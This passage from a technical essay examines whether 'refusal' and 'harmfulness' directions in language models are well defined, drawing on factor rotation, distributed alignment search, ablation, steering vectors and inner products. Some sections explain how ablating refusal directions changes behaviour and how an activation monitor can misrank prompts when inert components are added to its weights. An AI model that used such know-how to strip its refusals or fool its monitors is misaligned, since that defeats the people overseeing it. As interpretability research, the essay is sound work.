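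Confirmatory analysis works well for questions about the number of factors. *Do Personality Traits Predict Individual Differences in Excitatory and Inhibitory Learning?* reports that it supported separating fear from anxiety in Gray's theory. It is less useful for choosing between rotated descriptions. For the four mental tests, one psychologist could predict that each test loads on only one of two abilities, and another that each test's loadings on a general factor and a contrast are equal in size. Both predictions imply the same correlations, so the data could refute both but could never support one over the other.

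Tuazon and colleagues warn that the result of a target rotation can be sensitive to the exact loadings a researcher specifies. An analysis with enough factors relative to tests can also match a target by chance. If m factors span a random subspace of the space of p tests, the closest axis in that subspace has a cosine of about √(m/p) with any target. With 20 tests, the cosine is about 0.5 for five factors and 0.71 for ten, so a psychologist could find moderate support for almost any theory in pure noise.

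The risk is greater in language models when the target is a set of labels for prompts. Suppose a researcher records 4,096 coordinates for each of 200 prompts, and no prompt's activation is a linear combination of the others. For any set of 200 labels, some direction will reproduce the labels exactly, even if the researcher assigned them by tossing a coin. Success on the original prompts is therefore no evidence that the direction represents refusal. The researcher needs to test the direction on new prompts and compare it with directions fitted to shuffled labels.

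Arditi and colleagues used separate prompts to choose among their candidate directions, but they were looking for a strong effect on behaviour, not testing a loading pattern. There doesn't seem to be a confirmatory model of harmfulness and refusal yet. A natural approach would be to predict in advance that the two have additive effects on the activations, then test this on prompts not used to estimate those effects.

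### Interventions and dormant pathways

Another reason to prefer an axis is that changing the activations along it has one specific effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation to find such axes. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the method as rotating the activations from two prompts, copying k of the rotated coordinates from the source prompt to the base prompt, and rotating the result back. DAS trains the rotation to make the network's outputs match the predictions of the researcher's simple causal model of the task.

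If h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, the new activation is

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where the k columns of P are perpendicular and have length one. Replacing P with PQ, where Q rotates the k columns among themselves, changes nothing because PQQᵀPᵀ = PPᵀ. DAS can therefore select a subspace, but it selects an axis only if k is one or the causal model assigns separate variables to separate parts of the subspace. It also assumes that the causal model is a reasonable account of the task.

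Training doesn't always succeed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for a subspace that represents the carried digit in arithmetic. Swapping the best subspace found gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% of new problems in one version of a model and 12.5% in another.

A successful intervention is harder to interpret. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that copying along a direction can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In their smallest example, a network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is always x. The first value doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant because it is always zero.

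Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying the third hidden value changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Copying along the diagonal between the first two values instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This second patch uses the difference in the first value, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second value from 0 to 2.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. They used DAS to look for a direction representing the order of the names. In a feedforward layer, copying along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although copying the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction was only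 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

A direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of test. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore, it still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject DAS, but they want evidence about the mechanism as well as the output.

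Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test would also reject the third hidden value in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. By their calculation, removing the part of that direction that has no effect on the output leaves only 20% of the effect. But this figure holds only if the remaining vector keeps its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, as copying along a direction requires, the output is 5 and the whole effect returns. The same happens for the supposedly illusory diagonal. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the broader objection but not the calculation.

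Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2's feedforward layer changed the final answer in only about 4% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. That seems too dismissive, because the effect is large for one direction in one layer. GPT-2 initially favours the correct name by odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference would lower those odds to roughly 6 to 1.

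The disagreement is partly about rotation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of the small network makes the faithful and illusory directions swap roles, so the distinction between them is artificial there. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix a feedforward layer with the residual stream. The evidence for an illusion in GPT-2 therefore relies on the model's division into components, which seems reasonable. But the residual stream itself has no such divisions to help choose an axis.

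The training objective causes a further problem. In the small network, copying along a unit vector v changes the output by (w₁·v)(w₂·v) times the difference between the inputs, where w₁ = (1, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 2, 1). This product is 1 for both the third value and the diagonal, but it can be as high as (1 + √10)/2, or about 2.08. Copying one direction can therefore move the output about twice as far as copying the whole hidden state does. Copying the remaining directions as well cancels the excess.

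*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the same thing can happen in any network, to a first approximation, and finds that it is common with DAS. In one example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single trained direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when DAS was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of to produce the largest possible effect. Copying the entire residual stream in Makelov and colleagues' experiment reduced the preference by 123.6%, and even their successful direction, at the same point in the network, had a larger effect than that.

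The main refusal studies haven't used DAS, but Wollschläger and colleagues also trained directions for their effect on behaviour. It would be useful to compare those effects with the effect of copying the whole activation from a refused prompt. Reblitz-Richardson's copying experiments come closer to this comparison, because they measure a harm direction's effect as a share of the full effect. Wollschläger and colleagues' condition of representational independence checks for separable changes inside the model, while Khindkar and Povarova's ablations show partly separable effects on two kinds of refusal. Researchers have therefore tried this criterion more than most, but not yet with a safeguard against inflated effects.

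### Conditions that change one factor

Causal representation learning studies when data determine the hidden causes behind them. One approach is to compare several environments, each of which changes a single factor. Suppose that the factors are uncorrelated, that two groups have the same loadings and unique variances, and that only factor k has a different variance. If the difference is δ, subtracting one group's covariance matrix from the other's gives

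Σ₂ − Σ₁ = δλₖλₖᵀ

where λₖ is the column of loadings for factor k. Everything else cancels, so the difference determines that column up to sign and scale. One such change for each factor fixes all the axes, without requiring sparse loadings or non-normal scores.

In the four-test example, suppose a second group has the same spread of spatial ability but a verbal variance of 4 instead of 1. The covariance between vocabulary and reading rises from 0.48 to 1.92, while the covariance between puzzles and mazes stays the same. In terms of the general and contrast factors, both variances rise to 2.5 and the factors become correlated at −0.6. This description also fits, but it requires three changes between the groups instead of one.

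The method is misleading when the environment changes a mixture of abilities. If a school selects children by the sum of their verbal and spatial ability, the variance of the general factor falls and the variance of the contrast stays the same. The same subtraction then returns the general factor, because the school selected for it. The axes describe how the environments differ, which may or may not correspond to separate abilities.

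A difference in means applies this method to averages. If factor k is the only factor whose mean differs between two sets of prompts, their average activations differ by a multiple of λₖ. Ordinary harmful and harmless prompts don't meet this condition because refusal changes along with harmfulness. Comparing the same prompts with and without an instruction to refuse everything would be better, since the instruction doesn't have to change how harmful a request is. However, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that instructed refusals depend on partly different activations from safety refusals, so the instruction might introduce a new factor.

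It may also be impossible to change harmfulness alone. If the model refuses because it recognises harm, making a request more harmful will usually change both quantities. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests provide the opposite kind of environment, since Zhao and colleagues found that refusal had changed in them but the harmfulness signal was mostly intact. These comparisons help, but no one seems to have combined enough environments to identify the axes.

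### Agreement with human correlations

Researchers can also compare directions with something measured outside the model. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) did this for 16 psychological scales, such as loneliness and extraversion, using questionnaires from 272 Taiwanese university students. For each scale, they gave a model questionnaire answers at the top or bottom of the range and took the difference between the average activations as that scale's direction. They then compared the cosines between the 16 directions with the correlations between the students' scores.

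The two sets of numbers correlated at 0.66 in Qwen 14B Instruct and 0.37 in Llama 8B Instruct. The correlation was no higher than 0.14 in any base model (one without instruction training). Similar wording in the questionnaires explained little of the agreement. This is good evidence that these concepts are arranged in the larger instruction-trained models somewhat as they are in the students' answers.

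The steering results were less consistent. Hsu and colleagues steered Llama 8B Instruct along each of 16 directions fitted by regression and measured how its answers changed on every scale. They subtracted row and column averages so that a direction that raised every answer would not count as specific. The remaining pattern had a statistically significant correlation of 0.28 with the human pattern. A separate run with nine difference-in-means directions gave a correlation of 0.14, which was not significant. The researchers call these experiments exploratory and say the results don't show that the model uses the directions to predict a person's answers.

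Even a perfect match would not be a reason to prefer one set of axes. If the cosines between directions exactly equalled the human correlations, the cosines between any mixtures of those directions would equal the correlations between the same mixtures of scales. Extraversion and neuroticism would therefore fit the human data exactly as well as impulsivity and anxiety. The comparison tests the arrangement of the directions as a whole, and whoever wrote the questionnaires chose the axes.

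An outside variable can be a reason to prefer one axis if theory links the variable to that axis alone. Gray thought drugs were such a variable for anxiety. But Tuazon and colleagues note that a variable may be related to a factor without fully explaining it. For refusal, researchers could ask people to rate requests for severity, illegality and offensiveness, then check whether steering along each proposed direction changes the model's corresponding judgements. I have found no such test for refusal.

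### Which criteria would agree

If a model had a canonical refusal axis, several of these criteria should lead to it, but they would not always give the same vector for it. The small network of Makelov and colleagues computes only one quantity, x, so it is clear what its axis represents. But the hidden values move along (1, 0, 1) as x changes, while the output depends on them through (0, 2, 1). The cosine between these vectors is only 0.32, and the direction along which copying hidden values from one input to another changes the output most lies halfway between them.

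A description of a canonical axis would therefore need to include both the direction in which earlier layers move the activations and the direction to which later layers respond. Differences in means and changes of environment estimate the first direction, while the rate at which refusal changes with each coordinate estimates the second. DAS can return a direction between the two. In GPT-2's residual stream, the direction DAS found had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the attention heads were most sensitive.

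Each description should replicate separately. Environments that change refusal in different ways should give the same first direction, and the second direction should be similar across prompts. Changing the activations along the first direction should change refusal about as much as the model's own variation along it would, without relying on a dormant pathway. Sparse methods should also find the first direction if refusal is rare in the data and varies independently of the other factors. A successful confirmatory model or a match with human correlations would be compatible with the axis, but a rotated set of axes could often fit equally well.

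Cheng and colleagues found low cosines between refusal vectors, but this is weak evidence against a canonical axis, because vectors trained for their effect may lie closer to the second direction than a difference in means does. Joad and colleagues found that directions from different datasets disagreed, which is stronger evidence because both directions were differences in means. The disagreement could still come from other differences between the datasets, so a comparison that changes only refusal would be more informative.

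## Which claims survive a change of axes

A researcher who says that a model has a refusal direction may mean that a classifier can read refusal from the activations, that adding a vector causes refusal, or that one particular axis represents refusal. These claims depend on the choice of axes to different degrees. We can compare them by changing the axes or the vector and checking which claims remain true. Yao and colleagues measure a claim's strength by the largest set of changes under which it remains true, because almost any claim can be made to hold by allowing fewer changes.

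### Eight claims and four changes

Four changes matter most for claims about directions:

1. Changing the sign or scale replaces a vector v with −v or 2v.
2. Rotating within a subspace replaces the named axes with others that span the same subspace.
3. An invertible linear map replaces every activation x with Ax and adjusts the surrounding computation so that the outputs stay the same. A steering vector v becomes Av. Classifier weights w become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A, and the classifier's score doesn't change because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ax) = w·x.
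4. Adding an inert vector replaces v with v + n, where adding n to the activations has no effect on the behaviour in question.

| Claim | Sign or scale | Rotation within the subspace | Invertible linear map | Inert vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is linearly decodable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The concept occupies k dimensions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if k is an exact count | The number does, the subspace doesn't |
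| Ablating the whole subspace removes the behaviour | Yes | Yes | No, unless the ablation rule changes too | No |
| This vector steers the behaviour | Scale yes, sign no | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two concepts are orthogonal | Yes | Yes, if both axes turn together | No | No |
| This axis means harmfulness | Yes, if the sign is recorded | No | Yes | No |
| The model has n refusal features | Yes | Only as a count of dimensions | Only as a count of dimensions | No |
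| A monitor reading this direction detects harmful requests | Yes, if the threshold changes too | No | Yes | No |

Claims of decodability survive any change of axes because they require only that some classifier works and don't name a vector. The claim that a particular axis means harmfulness fails under rotation. If h is the harmfulness direction and r is the refusal direction, the axes h + r and h − r describe the plane containing them as completely as h and r do. The claim would be stronger if the activations themselves had preferred axes, which Zhao and colleagues tested for in CLIP.

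The number of dimensions is less stable in practice than it appears in the table, because researchers usually count the dimensions needed to reach some share of the variance, and that share depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 0.5. The first accounts for 95% of the total, so a 90% threshold gives one dimension. If we stretch the second coordinate threefold, its variance becomes 4.5 and the first accounts for only 67%, so the same threshold gives two dimensions.

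Counting features is even harder. If v causes refusal and n is inert, then v + n also causes refusal, so a researcher who counts every distinct vector would count two refusal features spanning two dimensions. Favoring sparse codes in SAE training removes some of this freedom, but some features still change from run to run, although they can span much the same subspace. Training also measures reconstruction error by Euclidean length, so stretching a coordinate can change which dictionary the SAE learns.

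A claim that includes a steering strength depends on the length of the steering vector. Yao and colleagues note that one common steering method rescales its vectors to similar lengths across behaviours, while another leaves them at the length computed from the activations. A strength of 5 can therefore change the activations much more in one study than in another.

### Ablating an axis and ablating a plane

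Suppose a behaviour depends only on the sum h₁ + h₂ of two coordinates, and an activation is at (3, 1), so the sum is 4. Ablating the horizontal axis leaves (0, 1), with a sum of 1, and ablating the vertical axis leaves (3, 0), with a sum of 3, so each ablation removes only part of the sum. Ablating the diagonal (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), with a sum of 0. The sum is 0 for every activation after this ablation, because whatever remains is at right angles to (1, 1), so its coordinates add to 0.

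Ablating the whole plane leaves (0, 0) whichever axes we use to describe it. In general, if the columns of a matrix B span a subspace, ablating the subspace subtracts B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀx from x. Replacing B with BT, where T is any invertible matrix, gives

BT(TᵀBᵀBT)⁻¹TᵀBᵀ = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

so the result is the same even for axes that aren't at right angles. A report that the horizontal axis accounts for three quarters of the effect describes the chosen axes as well as the model, but a report that the plane accounts for all of it does not.

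The claim about the plane is also less informative, because the plane includes the direction (1, −1), which has no influence on the behaviour. Ablating the entire activation space would remove every behaviour in any basis, so a result for a subspace is most useful when no smaller subspace gives the same result.

Ablation also depends on which vectors are orthogonal, and rescaling an axis changes that. If we stretch the second coordinate threefold and adjust the later computation to match, the activation (3, 1) becomes (3, 3), the behaviour depends on h₁ + h₂/3, and the vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 3). Ablating (1, 3) leaves (1.8, −0.6), for which h₁ + h₂/3 is 1.6, down from 4. So 40% of the effect remains, even though the network computed the same function before ablation and we ablated the corresponding vector.

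The direction that now removes everything is (3, 1), which is proportional to the new readout (1, 1/3). So complete ablation picks out the direction that later layers respond to. Under a linear map, that direction changes in the same way as classifier weights, while a difference in means changes in the same way as a steering vector. The two coincided before the stretch only because of how the coordinates were scaled. An ablation rule that specified both the vector to subtract and the readout to set to zero would have the same effect before and after the stretch.

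### Steering vectors and monitors

Adding an inert vector to a steering vector doesn't change its effect on refusal, but adding one to a monitor's weights can make the monitor rank prompts incorrectly. Suppose refusal depends only on the first of two coordinates, and the second tracks whether a prompt is about chemistry, so (0, 1) is inert. Steering with (1, 0) and with (1, 1) then has the same effect on refusal. But a monitor with weights (1, 1) scores a harmless chemistry question at (0, 3) as 3 and a harmful request at (2, 0) as 2. A monitor with weights (1, 0) ranks them correctly.

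A monitor can safely ignore a direction along which the activations never vary, because adding it to the monitor's weights shifts every score by the same amount. Finding vectors that have no effect when used for steering requires a sensitive test of behaviour. In one set of experiments by Venkatesh and Kurapath, random vectors at right angles to the steering vector scored 96 to 102% as high as the steering vector, another sign that the scores barely responded to steering.

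A good steering vector and a good monitor for the same feature can also point in very different directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* that the vector representing a feature and the vector that reads it can be almost perpendicular. For example, if a feature adds v = (1, 10) to the activation, the weights w = (1, 0) read it as w·v = 1, but the cosine between w and v is only 0.10. This requires at least one long vector, because if both lengths and w·v are close to 1, the cosine must be too.

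A low cosine between a refusal probe and a refusal steering vector is weak evidence that they concern different things. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts classifier weights into steering vectors consistently under every invertible linear map is the one that always returns zero. A useful conversion needs an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. A vector that steers a model may also not work as a monitor, so each use needs its own test.

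### Cosines depend on an inner product

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71. If we stretch the second coordinate threefold, they become (1, 0) and (1, 3), with a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32. Keeping the original vectors and replacing the ordinary dot product with u₁v₁ + 9u₂v₂ has the same effect. More generally, an inner product has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. If M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are orthogonal. Any two vectors that don't lie on the same line are orthogonal under some choice of M, so a claim that two concepts are orthogonal is incomplete unless it specifies the inner product.

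*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows how this freedom arises in recommendation systems. It studies linear models that give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. Doubling one coordinate of every user vector and halving that coordinate of every item vector leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. If training penalises only the size of the predictions, every such rescaling gives an equally good solution. In one case, such a rescaling made every pair of different items orthogonal.

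If training instead penalises the sizes of the user and item vectors separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues point out that unique cosines are not necessarily the best measure of similarity. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that permitted rescalings of one trained model gave very different similarities between items.

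Language models allow the same rescaling in one place, at the final normalisation step, which multiplies each coordinate of the activation by its own gain. The model then takes the dot product of the result with each token's unembedding vector. Tripling one gain and dividing the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector by three leaves the outputs unchanged, as long as the model doesn't reuse those vectors to represent its input. This changes the cosines between unembedding vectors but not the residual stream before normalisation, where researchers usually measure refusal directions.

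Axes can be changed more freely inside an attention head than in the residual stream. The head compares tokens through dot products between vectors called queries and keys, so multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves the result unchanged. Yao and colleagues point out that a method for saving memory by discarding tokens with similar keys could therefore discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Some methods of encoding token positions reduce this freedom without removing it. Cosines in the residual stream are more reliable, because the usual normalisation there depends on ordinary length, which rules out most stretches.

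### A proposed inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed choosing the inner product by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. For example, a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female. A causal inner product makes all such pairs orthogonal.

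To find one, they assume that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says nothing about the value of a separable one. This narrows the choice but leaves one free number for each dimension. Setting all of these to one gives

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening, which means transforming the vectors so that they have the same variance in every direction.

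This inner product does not change under any invertible linear map A, because the map turns C into ACAᵀ, and (Au)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀC⁻¹v. In the example above, if C starts as the identity matrix, the cosine is 0.71 both before and after the stretch. However, the result now depends on the vocabulary. Researchers could do the same for refusal with the covariance of activations across prompts, but the cosines would then depend on the prompts. Reblitz-Richardson's cosine of 0.977 for GPT-OSS is partly corrected in this way, since rescaling each coordinate to the same variance corrects for stretched coordinates but not for other linear maps.

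Park and colleagues tested their proposal in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on 27 concepts, such as male to female and singular to plural. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen". For all but one concept, pairs left out of the average lined up with the direction better than random pairs did. Most directions were nearly orthogonal to one another. Adding the male-to-female steering vector to the final activation made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" relative to "king".

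Near-orthogonality turned out to be weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work and a follow-up study, applied the same whitening to other cases. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Categories made of unrelated words, such as "toaster" and "penguin", and an untrained model's random unembedding vectors gave similar results. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly orthogonal. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are still close to orthogonal.

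The steering result isn't independent support either. Steering at the final layer changes the odds of "King" against "king" by an amount that depends only on the dot product of the steering vector with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues obtained the steering vector by multiplying the concept direction by C⁻¹, so that dot product is the causal inner product again. The agreement among left-out word pairs is better evidence, because whitening alone would not produce it.

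Larger values between related concepts could also be informative, but some of those concepts share words. The French-to-German and French-to-Spanish directions both subtract French words, which tends to make their cosine positive, as the shared benign prompts did for refusal directions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still treats near-zero values of this inner product as a sign that concepts are separable, so reporting values for meaningless categories alongside them would help.

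The method also doesn't apply directly to refusal. It covers only the final layer, and most refusal directions come from earlier layers. It is also limited to concepts that changing one token can express, whereas a refusal is a whole response.

### What predicting the next token determines

A model's output probabilities restrict its final activations. Let f(x) be the final activation for a text x, and let g(y) be the unembedding vector of token y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that under certain conditions, if two such models have the same output probabilities, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map.

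The proof for models with the same number of dimensions d is short. Choose a reference token y₀ and let g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is f(x)·g₀(y). If a second model f̃, g̃ always gives the same probabilities, then

f(x)·g₀(y) = f̃(x)·g̃₀(y)

for every text and token. Now choose d tokens whose vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix G. Let G̃ contain the second model's vectors for the same tokens. Then Gᵀf(x) = G̃ᵀf̃(x), so f(x) = G⁻ᵀG̃ᵀf̃(x), and the matrix G⁻ᵀG̃ᵀ is the linear map.

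The theorem's diversity condition requires the vectors g₀(y) and the activations f(x) each to span all d dimensions. With K possible outputs there are only K − 1 nonzero vectors g₀(y), so d can be at most K − 1, as *Exponential Family Attention* (2025) notes for classification. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is large enough for 4,096 dimensions. But if researchers recorded only whether a model refused, there would be two outputs, and the theorem could determine at most one dimension.

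In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extended the result to models that fail the diversity condition or have different numbers of dimensions. If two such models have the same outputs, the parts of their activations that affect the output are still related by a linear map. The remaining parts, which correspond to inert vectors at the final layer, can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. If a classifier reads a concept only from those remaining parts in one model, the concept may not be decodable in the other.

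*All or None* also proves that some linear properties hold in every model with the same output distribution or in none. Suppose a linear classifier on the final activation for a request reproduces the odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would give if then asked whether the request was harmful. If it does so because the activation after the question is a linear function of the activation before it, within the parts that affect the output, then every model with the same output probabilities allows such a classifier.

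The theorem does not guarantee that angles are preserved. It does not rule out two models that produce identical probabilities even though the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions at the final layer is 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other.

The theory is a limited guide to real models because separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities, and Llama and Gemma don't share a vocabulary. Roeder and colleagues did find that, as models and datasets grew, learned representations came closer to being linear transformations of each other. The theorems also cover only the final activation, so they don't determine how much freedom remains in the middle layers, where most refusal experiments take place.

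### Whether fixed weights settle the matter

A trained model's coordinates and weights are fixed, so the angle between two of its directions is a fact about that model and not a convention. Yao and colleagues accept this. In Llama 2, for example, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is 0.1, so ablating one removes only 1% of the other's squared length. A developer who monitors or steers only that model can use such numbers without knowing whether they hold for any other.

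But fixing the weights resolves only the ambiguity from linear maps. We can still rotate axes within a subspace or add an inert vector without changing the weights, so these ambiguities are just as much of a problem in a single trained model. In the example where behaviour depends on h₁ + h₂, we can learn from the weights that the sum controls the behaviour, but not whether to describe the plane by its two coordinates or by their sum and difference.

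The objection also doesn't support claims about models in general. Yao and colleagues argue that a geometric property not determined by the function a model computes is specific to one set of weights and the training that produced it. To claim that the property holds more generally, researchers would have to show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs.

Angles between directions may be more reproducible than the theory of next-token prediction guarantees. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, although the training objective doesn't require it. Marconato and colleagues note that principal components often reveal parallel differences between word vectors, which would be hard to see if training left large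 distortions in the parts of the representations that don't affect the output. In McCann's small Pythia models, much of the difference between seeds was a rotation, which preserves cosines.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, also report that a single rotation relates independently trained CLIP models. This is less surprising, because CLIP's training compares images and captions by their cosines, and they prove that rotations are the only linear changes that preserve all of those cosines. They also prove that whitening can determine the axes of such models up to order and sign if the underlying components all differ in strength. Like principal components, those axes depend on a rule about variance.

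A direct test for refusal would be to train the same chat model from several seeds and measure the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in each one, using the same prompts, layer and token positions. If the cosine stayed close to 0.1, that value would be a reproducible result of that training method.
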